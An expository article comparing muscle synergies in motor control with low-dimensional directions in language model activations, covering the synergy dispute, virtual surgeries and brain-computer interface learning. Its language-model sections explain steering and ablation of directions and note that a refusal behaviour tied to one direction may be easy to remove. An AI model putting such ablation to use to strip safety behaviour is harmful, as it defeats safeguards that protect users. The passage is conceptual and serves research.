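# Low-dimensional synergies in motor control and in language models

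## The degrees-of-freedom problem and its counterpart in language models

Motor control is the science of how nervous systems produce movement. A body has many more muscles and joints than any single movement needs, so it can make the same movement in countless ways. One of the field's oldest problems is to explain what determines which way it uses. Some researchers hold that the nervous system simplifies the task by driving muscles in a few fixed groups, which they call synergies.

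Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have surplus degrees of freedom. Each step of their computation uses thousands of internal numbers, while the behaviour people care about, such as whether a model answers or refuses a request, often has only a few possible outcomes. Researchers do not yet know whether a few shared patterns among those numbers control the behaviour. The answer matters in practice because a safety behaviour that depends on one pattern may be easy to strengthen and just as easy to remove. Some experiments have found evidence of a few patterns, and others of many patterns or curved structures. The patterns may also look few only because of how researchers measure and train the models.

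### Bernstein's blacksmiths

The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein (1896–1966) used rapid sequences of photographs to study workers, including professional blacksmiths striking a chisel with a hammer. According to *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools*, he saw that the path of the hammer's tip varied less from stroke to stroke than the paths of the joints in the arm that held it. Bernstein called this "repetition without repetition", which *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* explains as repeating a task with the joints or muscles following a different course each time.

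The history is more complicated than the anecdote. Biryukova and Sirotkina (2020), in *Forward to Bernstein*, describe his 1923 hammer paper as a comparison of two strokes, one with the arm swinging out from the shoulder and one in a vertical plane, to see which moved the hammerhead faster. The outward swing did, with smaller movements at the joints. Martin, Reimann and Schöner (2019), in *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance*, find two faults in the original report on variability. Bernstein aligned the repetitions by their end instead of by the starting posture, and he directly compared variability in spatial position with variability in body posture, which is a different kind of quantity. They add that the underlying idea has held up.

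A degree of freedom is a quantity in a system that can vary independently of the others, such as the angle of a joint. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* counts seven in an arm without its hand, but the position of a target in space takes only three numbers to specify. A system with more degrees of freedom than its task needs is redundant, and a redundant arm can reach the same target in more than one posture. Bernstein considered this redundancy the basic difficulty of coordination.

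The abundance of solutions does not by itself show that the nervous system faces a problem. Martin and colleagues point out that its wiring could simply produce one of the many solutions, in which case only scientists would have a problem, that of finding out which one. They argue that flexibility is evidence against this, since people use different solutions under different conditions.

The modern version of the hammer observation repairs Bernstein's comparison by describing everything in terms of joint angles. Martin and colleagues model an arm that moves a pointer across a flat surface using four joints, at the collarbone, shoulder, elbow and wrist. A small change δθ in the four angles shifts the pointer by Jδθ, where J is a matrix that depends on the posture. When Jδθ = 0, the joints move but the pointer does not. Because there are four angles and only two pointer coordinates, the joints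 can change in two independent directions without moving the pointer. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of internal states that give the same outcome, which here means all the postures that share one pointer position. In many tasks and many parts of the body, researchers have found that repeated movements vary more along this manifold than in directions that would change the outcome.

### The synergy model

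A synergy is a group of elements driven together by one control variable. Bernstein described early examples in the joints. Biryukova and Sirotkina report that when Bernstein and a colleague analysed the seven arm angles of a person eating with a spoon, the angles fell into three independent groups: the rotation of the forearm, two movements of the wrist, and three rotations of the shoulder linked to the bending of the elbow.

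For muscles, the standard model is a single line of algebra:

m(t) = W c(t)

*A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* (Dal’Bello, Berger and colleagues, 2026) defines m as a list of the nonnegative activations of M muscles. W is a table with M rows and N columns, in which each column is one synergy that fixes how strongly each muscle takes part. The list c holds N commands, one for each synergy. Control takes less effort because only the commands change from moment to moment, and N is smaller than M.

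In a made-up example, two synergies control four muscles. Each muscle's activation is its weight in the first synergy times the command for that synergy, plus its weight in the second synergy times the command for that one.

| Muscle | Weight in synergy 1 | Weight in synergy 2 | Activation when c = (0.8, 0.2) | Activation when c = (0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
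| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Muscle 3 takes part in both synergies, which the model allows. Controlling the four muscles separately over a hundred moments would take 400 numbers. The synergy scheme takes 208, with eight for the fixed table and 200 for the commands. But muscle 1 is always twice as active as muscle 2, whatever the commands, so the scheme cannot produce a movement that needs muscle 2 to work harder than muscle 1 unless the table changes. Bizzi and Cheung (2013), in *The neural origin of muscle synergies*, count this restriction as a benefit because it shrinks the space of commands that the nervous system has to search.

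### Finding the groupings in a recording

Researchers can't observe W or c directly, so they tape electrodes over the muscles, record the electrical activity, and look for a small set of patterns that reproduces it. *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies usually record 8 to 19 muscles for the arm and 8 to 16 for walking, out of more than 600 in the body.

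Principal component analysis represents each muscle as an axis and each moment of the recording as a point, so the recording forms a cloud of points. The method finds the line along which the cloud spreads most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each line represents a pattern of activity across muscles. If the cloud is nearly flat, a few lines describe almost all of it. However, the patterns can contain negative weights, which are hard to interpret because a muscle cannot be less active than at rest.

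Non-negative matrix factorisation avoids this by allowing only zero or positive numbers in both W and the commands, so its patterns can only add together, as muscle contractions do. It usually starts from random guesses for the two tables and adjusts them step by step to reduce the difference between the recording and its reconstruction. Different starting guesses can produce different answers, so researchers commonly run the procedure many times and compare the results.

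Either way, they need to measure how good the reconstruction is. Muscle researchers commonly use the variance accounted for, or variance explained, which is one minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared recorded values. If the two moments in the table above were the whole recording, the squares of the eight activations would add up to 1.66. Deleting synergy 2 without changing anything else would give squared errors that add up to 0.50, so synergy 1 alone would explain about 70 per cent. The fit would be very uneven, however, with muscles 1 and 2 reconstructed perfectly and muscle 4 reconstructed as zero. Chen and colleagues therefore advise checking the figure for each muscle as well as the total.

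Singh, Iqbal and colleagues (2018) note in *A Systematic Review on Muscle Synergies* that this measure calculates activity relative to zero, whereas the related statistic R² calculates it relative to the average. The score therefore reflects how well a reconstruction reproduces steady background activity as well as changes in activity.

The number of synergies a study reports depends on the researcher's cutoff. Many studies take the smallest number that passes a threshold, and Chen and colleagues find thresholds from 80 to 95 per cent. Four to six synergies are typical for posture, walking and arm movements in healthy people, though published counts for walking alone range from two to six. Niyo and Valero-Cuevas (2024), in *A Commentary on Latash*, call the retained patterns "coarse synergies" and argue that the discarded "fine synergies" can hold subtle but informative features of behaviour.

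A single pattern can already be useful in engineering. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological and Robotic Grasp* (Valero-Cuevas and Santello, 2017) reports that when people shaped their hands around imagined objects, the first principal components accounted for more than half of the variance in finger-joint angles. Engineers built a robotic hand, the Pisa/IIT SoftHand, around the first component alone, with one motor moving several fingers at once. Valero-Cuevas and Santello suspect that the hand can grasp different objects because its soft construction lets the fingers give way where the single pattern does not fit. Even for muscles, researchers hotly debate whether synergies exist in the nervous system or only in the data, according to *Neural Network Models for Spinal Implementation of Muscle Synergies*.

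### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an adjustment, partly from the lists of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and adds it to the list. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries, or coordinates. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

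The weights are a separate set of numbers, usually billions, that determine how each layer computes its adjustment. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while the model runs, whereas the activations differ with every input. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, more selective material. Fine-tuning changes the weights again and produces much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

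A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the coordinates of an activation. Researchers often obtain one by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. Research on controlling models often uses two operations on directions, both of which can be shown with a list of two numbers.

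Suppose the activation is h = (3, 1) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of h along v is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding the direction with strength 2 gives h + 2v = (4.2, 2.6), which raises the amount along v to 4.6. Changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations in this way while it runs is called steering. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the amount of it in h, which gives h − 2.6v = (1.44, −1.08). The amount along v is then zero, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

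Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same step, while ablating one removes an amount that depends on the activation. After ablation, all two-number activations lie on a single line because they have lost one of their two degrees of freedom. An activation with 4,096 coordinates still has 4,095 degrees of freedom after the same operation, so it is remarkable if such a small cut changes what a model does. Researchers can also ablate a whole subspace, which is a set of directions and all their combinations, in the same way.

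Changes to the weights can also be low-dimensional. Each layer stores its weights in matrices, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. Fine-tuning may change all of them independently. A low-rank update instead restricts the change to the product of a tall, thin matrix P and a short, wide matrix Q. If P has eight columns and Q has eight rows, they contain 65,536 entries in total. For an activation x, the update contributes P(Qx). Q computes eight coefficients from x, and P uses them to combine eight fixed patterns, which are its columns. This has the same form as the synergy model, with the columns of P in place of W and the eight coefficients in place of the commands.

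### Setting the two side by side

The table below is an analogy built from these definitions. The motor-control studies described above make no claim about language models.

| In movement | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Muscle activations at one moment | Coordinates of the activation for one token at one layer |
| Movement outcome, such as where the hammer lands | Output behaviour, such as refusing a request |
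| Synergy: a fixed pattern across muscles | Shared direction: a fixed pattern across coordinates |
| Command that drives the synergy | Amount of the activation that lies along the direction |
| Uncontrolled manifold: postures that leave the hand in place | Activations that lead to the same behaviour |

Language has a further source of redundancy that hammering lacks, because more than one output can be correct. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* gives the example of pointing at a line, where every spot on the line is equally correct and many postures can reach each spot. Similarly, a polite refusal can be worded in many ways, and many internal states could produce each wording.

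In *MetaMorph*, Gupta, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, to control a hundred simulated robots of different shapes. Each token represented one body part instead of a piece of text. Citing Bernstein, they reported that motor synergies had emerged in the learned attention, and they offered this as a partial explanation of how one network could control so many bodies. The result makes it plausible that training can produce such groupings in a transformer. But the groupings could have emerged because of the robots' limbs and the demands of walking, so the result doesn't show whether training on text produces them too.

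Bones and tendons couple the muscles of an arm whatever the nervous system does, so control engineers distinguish the controller from the "plant", the thing under control. A language model has no such dividing line. Its later layers respond to a change in an earlier one somewhat as a limb responds to a push, but the same training process sets both the weights that might count as the controller and those that might count as the body. The contrast is not absolute, because nervous systems and bodies evolved together, as Valero-Cuevas and Santello stress. But a physiologist can still cut a nerve and see what the muscles do without it, whereas a researcher who wants to make the equivalent cut in a model has to decide where the controller ends.

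The units also differ, since a muscle is a physical object that can only pull, while a coordinate of an activation can be negative and may not mean anything by itself. The model is easier to measure, because researchers can read every coordinate exactly, whereas electrode recordings can miss some muscles.

### Four tests

Finding a few patterns in a recording is weak evidence that the system has only a few controls. In *Modularity for Sensorimotor Control*, d'Avella and Pai (2010) accepted low dimensionality as support for modular control but held that stronger evidence would come from intervening on the system and testing what modularity predicts. Motor research suggests four such tests, each with a counterpart for language models.

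*Few variables account for the variation.* In muscles, the number of variables is the number of synergies above a threshold, and in a language model it is the number of principal components that cover most of the variance in the activations. Both numbers depend on the threshold and on how varied the data are. Similar prompts will produce low-dimensional activations in any model, just as a single repeated movement will produce low-dimensional recordings from any arm.

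*The same variables recur across tasks.* Bizzi and Cheung report that when frogs jump, swim, walk, kick or wipe irritants off their skin, each behaviour combines synergies shared with other behaviours and synergies of its own. They concede that the synergies for all behaviours together might outnumber the muscles, in which case each task would look low-dimensional but the whole repertoire would not. Groupings can also change with conditions. Biryukova and Sirotkina report that in Bernstein's recordings of pianists, the coordination of elbow and wrist stayed the same from soft playing to loud but changed fundamentally with tempo. In a language model, a direction found with one set of prompts should have the same function on other topics, in other languages and in longer conversations.

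*Intervening on the variables changes behaviour.* Bizzi and Cheung report that when physiologists stimulated two sites in a frog's spinal cord at once, the resulting pattern of forces in 83 per cent of cases matched the sum of the patterns from stimulating each site alone. The corresponding experiments on a language model are steering, which adds a direction to test whether it can produce a behaviour, and ablation, which removes the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Both need a comparison with random directions of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is hard to interpret, because a redundant system may produce the same result another way.

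*The variables limit what is easy to do or learn.* Dal'Bello and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a cursor by tensing their arm muscles while a computer translated the muscle activity into a virtual force. The experimenters then performed "virtual surgeries" that changed the direction in which each muscle pulled the cursor. After some surgeries, people could still push the cursor in every direction by combining their old synergies in new proportions. Other surgeries made this impossible, although the individual muscles could still push the cursor in every direction if people learned new muscle patterns. If the nervous system controlled each muscle separately, both types of surgery should have been equally easy to adapt to, but people adapted more slowly to the surgeries that required new patterns.

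NICHD, the child-health institute of the US National Institutes of Health, reports a similar result from monkeys that moved a cursor through a brain implant. The monkeys relearned the task easily when they could use their usual patterns of neural activity, and with difficulty when it required patterns outside the usual range. The matching experiment for a language model is to fine-tune it towards two behaviours that its weights could support equally well, only one of which its existing directions can produce. If a few directions control the model's behaviour, the one they can produce should take less training. The update must be free to use many directions, because a low-rank update would impose the limit that the experiment is testing.

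## The dispute over muscle synergies

A few patterns can reproduce recordings from many muscles, but researchers disagree about where those patterns come from. Bizzi, Cheung and d'Avella hold that circuits in the nervous system store groupings of muscles and combine them to produce movement. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012) showed in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies* that the anatomy of a limb and the choice of task can produce similar patterns even when the nervous system does not control the muscles in groups. Scholz, Schöner and Latash think the nervous system keeps the outcome of a movement stable and lets muscles and joints vary in ways that don't disturb it.

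### Evidence for stored groupings

Much of the evidence for stored groupings comes from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, which activates muscles without voluntary movement. Physiologists placed an electrode in the lower part of a frog's spinal cord, passed a current through it, and measured the force at the end of the hind leg. They repeated this with the leg in different positions to obtain a map of forces, called a force field. Stimulating other sites produced other types of force field. When the physiologists stimulated two sites together, the resulting field was usually the sum of the two separate fields.

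Forces would also add if each muscle were controlled separately, so the addition does not by itself show that a circuit drives several muscles as a unit. Bizzi and Cheung support that claim with a simulation of the frog's leg. The muscle combinations that produced stable force fields in the simulation resembled the groups that spinal stimulation activated together in real frogs.

Experiments on frogs and monkeys fit this view. Some neurons in the frog's spinal cord fired in step with the activation of synergies rather than of individual muscles. In monkeys, researchers stimulated the motor cortex, a part of the brain that sends commands for voluntary movement. The resulting muscle activity broke down into synergies that matched the ones the animals used when they reached for and grasped objects naturally.

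Researchers can look for shared commands in people by checking whether muscles share a rhythm. Ortega-Auriol, Byblow and colleagues (2023), in *Muscle synergies are associated with intermuscular coherence and cortico-synergy coherence*, asked volunteers to push against a fixed handle in directions that each favoured one synergy. The muscles in a synergy shared a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second, which was stronger between muscles with large weights in that synergy. Researchers usually take this rhythm as a sign of input from structures below the cortex. They found no significant shared rhythm between the motor cortex and the individual muscles. This is good evidence that the muscles receive a common input, but muscles with a common input can still be capable of acting separately.

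Stimulation avoids the bias that comes from choosing a task, but Kutch and Valero-Cuevas point out that it, too, may not bring out every muscle pattern the animal can produce. A nervous system could contain the groupings that physiologists found and also be able to activate muscles independently of them. Bizzi and Cheung accept this, noting that the stretch reflex acts on individual muscles and that people can learn to control single motor units, each a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives.

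### Groupings that follow from the limb and the task

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas asked what a researcher would record if every muscle acted independently of the others. They assumed that each muscle becomes active in proportion to how much it is stretched and stays inactive when it shortens.

The anatomy then does the grouping. For a small movement, the changes in muscle length are

δl = R δθ

where δθ lists the changes in the joint angles and R is a table of moment arms, which determine how much each muscle lengthens when each joint turns. A leg model with 44 muscles and three joints has 44 length changes, but they are all combinations of the three columns of R. However someone pushes the leg, the length changes have at most three degrees of freedom. Muscles that cross the same joints stretch together, so they respond together, and a recording of their activity appears to contain synergies.

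To test this on real anatomy, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas used cadaver arms, in which no nervous system could coordinate the muscles. They tied the seven tendons of the index finger to computer-controlled motors that kept each one taut with a pull of 5 newtons. An experimenter moved the fingertip at random around a plane while the equipment recorded how far each tendon travelled. They then used the stretch rule to convert the tendon movements into simulated muscle activity. Two principal components accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in this activity in every specimen and posture.

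In the 44-muscle leg model, they simulated pushing the foot 10 centimetres in each of 16 directions. Five components accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in the simulated muscle activity. That is more than the two dimensions in which the foot moved, because the reflex rule treats stretching and shortening differently. When a joint with one muscle on each side bends, one muscle lengthens and the other shortens by a matching amount, so the length changes lie on a single line. But the rule activates only the muscle that lengthens, so bending and straightening produce two separate patterns of activity. The number of components therefore depends on the rule as well as on the joints, although the team found similar results with linear, exponential and S-shaped versions of the rule.

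In other postures, over large parts of the leg's range, the same five components still reconstructed more than 80 per cent of the simulated activity of every muscle. Researchers had treated this kind of generalisation as a sign that synergies come from the nervous system. The simulation shows that patterns can also recur across tasks because the skeleton is the same, which weakens recurrence as a test of neural origin.

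In a second experiment, Kutch and Valero-Cuevas made the argument without relying on reflexes. They fixed the cadaver's fingertip to a force sensor and pulled on the tendons in all 128 on-off combinations to measure what force each tendon produced. From this they calculated every pattern of muscle activation that would push the fingertip with a given force in each of 16 directions. They pooled all these patterns, including ones that a living person might never use, and found that as few as two components accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance. With seven muscles, that is a ratio of components to muscles of 0.29. Published studies that attributed synergies to the nervous system had reported five synergies for 19 muscles in human reaching, a ratio of 0.26, and six for 16 muscles in human balance, a ratio of 0.38.

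In a 14-muscle leg model, the same calculation gave seven components, only a modest reduction. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas acknowledge that if people pushing with a leg used far fewer than seven, the mechanics of this model would not explain it. They reason that the nervous system must be selecting muscle patterns if people use only a few of the many that would accomplish a task. When only a few patterns would work, observing them provides no information about how the nervous system is organised.

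They also describe an experiment that could settle the dispute. A person would push in every direction and with every strength the limb can manage. The possible muscle patterns for that whole range fill the entire space of muscle activations, so any reduction in dimension that remained in the recordings would have to come from the nervous system. They warn that the experiment might take too long or tire people out with electrodes in every muscle.

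### How the two sides answer each other

The cadaver study shows that low-dimensional recordings can arise without stored groupings, but not that they arise this way in living animals, because it simulated the muscle activity and assumed the independent stretch rule. Bizzi and Cheung give several reasons to think that mechanics is not the whole explanation.

Recordings of human walking and running usually yield four or five synergies, while the leg model predicted seven from mechanics alone. The difference would suggest that the nervous system adds restrictions of its own, a point the leg model paper credits to d'Avella. But the paper also acknowledges that nobody knows whether walking and pushing against a fixed object allow the same range of muscle patterns, so the comparison is loose.

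When researchers cut all the sensory nerves from a frog's hind leg, the force fields and the synergies for locomotion persisted. Stretch reflexes cannot have produced them, because the spinal cord no longer received any signal about stretch. However, the experiment does not rule out the other half of the mechanical argument, that synergies reflect limits on which muscle patterns can accomplish a task, because those limits remain the same without sensation.

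In people with mild to moderate impairment after a stroke, the synergies in the affected arm resembled those in the healthy arm, even though the arms moved very differently. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas reply that they would expect similar synergies from two arms with the same mechanics anyway. Cases in which the two arms' synergies differed are more informative. Some synergies in affected arms looked like mergers of healthy ones, and there was more merging in people with worse impairment. Others looked like fragments of healthy ones, and there were more fragments in people whose strokes had happened longer ago. Mechanics doesn't obviously explain these differences, since both arms have similar bones and tendons.

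Bizzi and Cheung also argue that development should produce a good match between synergies and mechanics. Newborns have a few basic patterns of leg activity, and toddlers add more. If feedback from muscles and tendons tunes the spinal circuits as a child grows, the circuits will come to reflect the shape of the adult's limbs. This is plausible, but it makes the dispute harder to resolve, because a synergy that fits the limb perfectly could then come from either the spinal circuits or the limb's mechanics.

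### Correcting only the errors that matter

In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan gave another reason to expect patterns in movement. They modelled the nervous system as an optimal feedback controller, which detects errors during a movement and makes the corrections that minimize task error and effort combined. It leaves alone any error that does not affect the task, because correcting it would take effort without improving the result.

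Suppose a person presses on two sensors, one with each index finger, and the forces must add up to 10 newtons. At some moment the two forces are wrong by e₁ and e₂, so the total is wrong by E = e₁ + e₂. The controller can change the forces by u₁ and u₂, at a cost of

(E + u₁ + u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

where r sets the price of effort. The cost is lowest when u₁ = u₂ = −E/(2 + r).

If one finger presses 1 newton too hard and the other presses 1 newton too softly, E is zero and the controller does nothing. If one finger presses 1 newton too hard and the other presses with the right force, a controller with r = 0.5 reduces both forces by 0.4 newtons. It changes the force that was already right because two small corrections take less effort than one large one.

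The two corrections are always equal, so a researcher who recorded them would find a single pattern with equal weights on both fingers. This pattern would look just like a synergy, although the controller stores no grouping and can move either finger alone. If the task instead required one force to exceed the other by 2 newtons, the corrections would become equal and opposite. The theory can therefore be tested against stored synergies, because patterns that come from optimal control should change with the goal, whereas stored groupings should persist even when they fit the task poorly.

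Borzelli, Berger and colleagues (2013) made one such comparison in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*. Volunteers pushed with an immobilised hand in 32 directions, at a fifth of their maximum force, while electrodes recorded 17 muscles. The researchers predicted the muscle activity in two ways. The first prediction was the pattern that would produce the required force with the smallest sum of squared muscle activations. The second allowed only combinations of the person's synergies and minimised the sum of squared commands.

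The synergy prediction was closer to the recordings, which favours stored groupings over minimising the effort of individual muscles. The comparison slightly favoured the synergies, because the researchers had extracted them from the same recordings they were trying to predict. Both predictions were far less accurate than a direct reconstruction from the synergies, so people apparently did not use the least effort by either measure. The result counts against one simple version of optimal control, but a test of average activity while people hold a steady force does not address Todorov and Jordan's theory, which concerns corrections to errors during a movement.

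Optimal control also gives reason to doubt that synergies would make control easier. In *Do muscle synergies reduce the dimensionality of behavior?*, Kuppuswamy and Harris (2014) point out that a controller with few commands may still have to keep track of many positions and speeds. In their simulations of a tethered mass and a jointed chain, synergies could reduce the number of variables needed to describe a movement, but the size of the reduction depended on the path and the set of synergies.

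### Stability of the outcome

In 1999, Scholz and Schöner introduced a calculation to test whether variation is harmless. It uses the uncontrolled manifold, which for the two fingers is the set of all pairs of forces that add up to 10 newtons. On a graph with one force on each axis, these pairs form a straight, downward-sloping line.

The table gives four made-up attempts at the task. Each finger's average force is 5 newtons, and a and b are the two fingers' deviations from 5 on a given attempt. The harmless part of the variation lies along the line and equals (a − b)²/2, while the harmful part is at right angles to it and equals (a + b)²/2. They add up to the total squared deviation, a² + b².

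| Attempt | Finger 1 (N) | Finger 2 (N) | Total (N) | Harmless part | Harmful part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

On the first attempt, a is 3 and b is −2, so the harmless part is 5²/2 = 12.5 and the harmful part is 1²/2 = 0.5. Averaged over the four attempts, the harmless variance is 13 times the harmful variance. If the fingers had varied by the same amounts but independently of each other, both parts would have been 3.5. The fingers must have been compensating for each other, one pressing harder when the other pressed more softly. In tasks with more elements, the harmless and harmful parts usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers divide each variance by its number of dimensions before comparing them.

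The same four attempts show a danger in counting components. Principal component analysis would find one pattern that accounts for 93 per cent of the variance, in which one force rises as the other falls and the total stays the same. The pattern that changes the total accounts for the remaining 7 per cent, and a researcher who kept only enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance would discard it. The problem comes from ranking patterns by variance, so it applies equally to a language model's activations.

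Latash and others who study stability see the surplus of elements as useful. *Neural Control of Redundant (Abundant) Systems as Algorithms Stabilizing Subspaces* (Akulin, Carlier and colleagues, 2015), which Latash co-wrote, uses the word "abundance" in place of redundancy. Spare elements let a person keep an action stable while responding to a disturbance or doing something else. In the paper's example, a person who slips while walking recovers differently every time but usually stays upright. Akulin and colleagues suspect that a single simple procedure produces all the different recoveries.

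Their model describes the task as a set of equations that the elements must satisfy, and control as feedback that pushes the elements back towards satisfying them. For the fingers there is one equation, f₁ + f₂ = 10. If each force changes at a rate proportional to the error in the total, with constants β₁ and β₂, the error changes at a rate of (β₁ + β₂) times its current value, so it shrinks to zero whenever β₁ + β₂ is negative. Constants of −1 and −1 work, and so do −3 and +1, although the second finger then responds in the wrong direction. In both cases the forces settle somewhere on the line f₁ + f₂ = 10, but the equation does not determine where.

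About half of all random choices of constants would stabilise this task. Akulin and colleagues found that with M equations the proportion falls roughly as 2⁻ᴹ, or about one in a thousand for ten equations. They therefore propose a rule for adjusting the feedback, starting with the most unstable variable. The rule requires no stored groupings and no calculation of the best solution.

When harmless variance exceeds harmful variance, something is stabilising the outcome the researcher chose to measure. The imbalance is also evidence against a rigid coupling in which one command drives both fingers up and down together, because every variation in that command would change the total. But it does not identify the mechanism, because it would arise both from the optimal controller of the previous section, which does not correct errors that cancel out, and from a controller with two synergies and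 well-chosen feedback.

### Virtual surgeries

These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary movement because the limb, the task and the nervous system all influence the same recording. A learning experiment can separate them better. Dal'Bello and colleagues accept that low-dimensional muscle activity may come from the task and from mechanics. They regard the virtual surgeries of Denise Berger, d'Avella and their colleagues as further support for modular control because those experiments tested a prediction about learning.

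When the arm is held still and the forces are small, the force at the hand is approximately f = Hm, where m is the muscle activity and each column of the matrix H gives the pull of one muscle. If people produce muscle activity only through synergies, then m = Wc, where the columns of W are the synergies and c contains the commands to them, and the force is HWc. In a virtual surgery, the computer that moves the cursor replaces H with a new matrix. The surgery is compatible if new commands c can still produce forces in every direction, and incompatible otherwise.

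For example, a synergy might always activate muscles A and B equally. Before surgery, A pulls the cursor right and B pulls it up, so the synergy moves the cursor up and to the right. If a surgery makes A pull left instead, the synergy moves the cursor up and to the left, and the person can adapt by using the synergy for different targets. If a surgery makes A pull right and B pull left with equal force, the pulls cancel and the cursor stays still no matter how strong the command is. The person can then move the cursor right only by activating A without B, which requires a new pattern.

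*Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke* describes people's slower adaptation to incompatible surgeries as a failure to learn the new muscle patterns. It concludes that a person's synergies determine which adaptations are feasible. The arm's mechanics cannot easily explain the difference, because the arm stayed in one position and both types of surgery were simulated in software. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the nervous system restricts muscle patterns, at least for a while.

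Difficulty adapting to incompatible virtual surgeries does not show that the restriction is built in. *Adaptation to Virtual Surgeries Across Multiple Practice Sessions* (Borzelli, Gurgone et al., 2022) found that after three daily sessions, people who practised with an incompatible surgery performed about as well as those with a compatible one. *Task space exploration improves adaptation after incompatible virtual surgeries* (Berger, Borzelli and d'Avella, 2022) found that exploring the task also helped people adapt. Strong habits could produce the same results as stored groupings. A person who has always activated two muscles together may need time to stop, whether a spinal circuit links the muscles or the person has never needed to separate them.

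*Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization* reports a related result over a longer period, in two monkeys that had real surgery to transfer tendons of muscles that move the fingers. Four synergies accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in muscle activity. The main synergies for bending and straightening the fingers remained stable, and the monkeys adapted by changing when and how strongly they activated them. If the synergies had come only from the way tendons stretch together, moving the tendons should have altered them. Two animals are a small sample, but this is some of the more direct evidence that synergies can persist after the anatomy they fitted has changed.

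### Learning inside and outside the usual neural patterns

A brain-computer interface bypasses the limb by converting recorded neural activity directly into the movement of a cursor. The researcher therefore knows exactly which signals control the cursor and can change their effects. *Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) used such an interface to test whether some patterns of brain activity are harder to produce than others.

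Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets using signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. At the start of each day, the team looked for patterns of activity shared across the electrodes and kept ten. They called the space of combinations of these ten patterns the intrinsic manifold. It contains the activity that a network normally produces, whatever the outcome, so it differs from the uncontrolled manifold.

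The interface first converted the electrode signals into amounts of the ten patterns, then converted those amounts into cursor velocity. The team altered the second step to create a within-manifold change, so the monkeys had to use familiar patterns for new purposes. They altered the first step to create an outside-manifold change, so good control required new combinations of activity across the electrodes. The monkeys then had several hundred attempts to recover their performance.

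The monkeys generally regained good control after within-manifold changes (42 sessions), but their performance mostly remained poor after outside-manifold changes (54 sessions). When the original interface returned, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it after a within-manifold change, a sign that they had learned something new. Outside-manifold changes produced no such after-effect.

Sadtler and colleagues checked whether the outside-manifold changes were just larger or more difficult. They matched the two types of change for how much they initially disrupted performance, how far the new control signals lay from the old ones, and how much individual electrodes would have to change their preferred directions. The monkeys' hands barely moved under either type. These checks make the result one of the clearest demonstrations that existing patterns limit learning, and the arm's tendons and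 reflexes cannot explain it.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how many patterns the brain uses. The best estimate averaged about ten but ranged from 4 to 16 depending on the day, and Sadtler and colleagues decline to name a true number because it probably depends on the animal's behaviour and skill. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* suggests that brain activity may be low-dimensional because the connections among neurons restrict it or because the experiment is too simple to bring out more dimensions. A task with eight targets on a flat screen could well leave some of the available patterns unused. But the task's simplicity alone would not explain why the monkeys found new patterns so much harder to learn.

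As with the virtual surgeries, practice helped, and Oby and colleagues later found that monkeys could gradually learn outside-manifold changes over several days. Existing patterns therefore affect how quickly an animal learns more than what it can eventually learn. Researchers have also proposed that the fast learning involves no new brain activity. The monkey may "re-aim", producing the activity it would normally use for a different target because that activity now sends the cursor to the right place. On this account, a few high-level commands, such as the direction of an intended movement, limit what the animal can learn in the short term.

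### One component in motor neurons, and the limits of compression

Two studies from 2025 tested low-dimensional control, one in the nerve cells that activate muscles and the other in signals from the brain and forearm.

In *A single low-dimensional neural component of spinal motor neuron activity*, Cabral, Inglis and colleagues (2025) used dense grids of electrodes on the skin to separate the activity of individual motor units. Volunteers pushed gently with an index finger, an ankle or a knee to make their force follow a fluctuating line on a screen. After the volunteers had practiced, the researchers selected three consecutive attempts with small errors and extracted two components from the motor units' firing rates.

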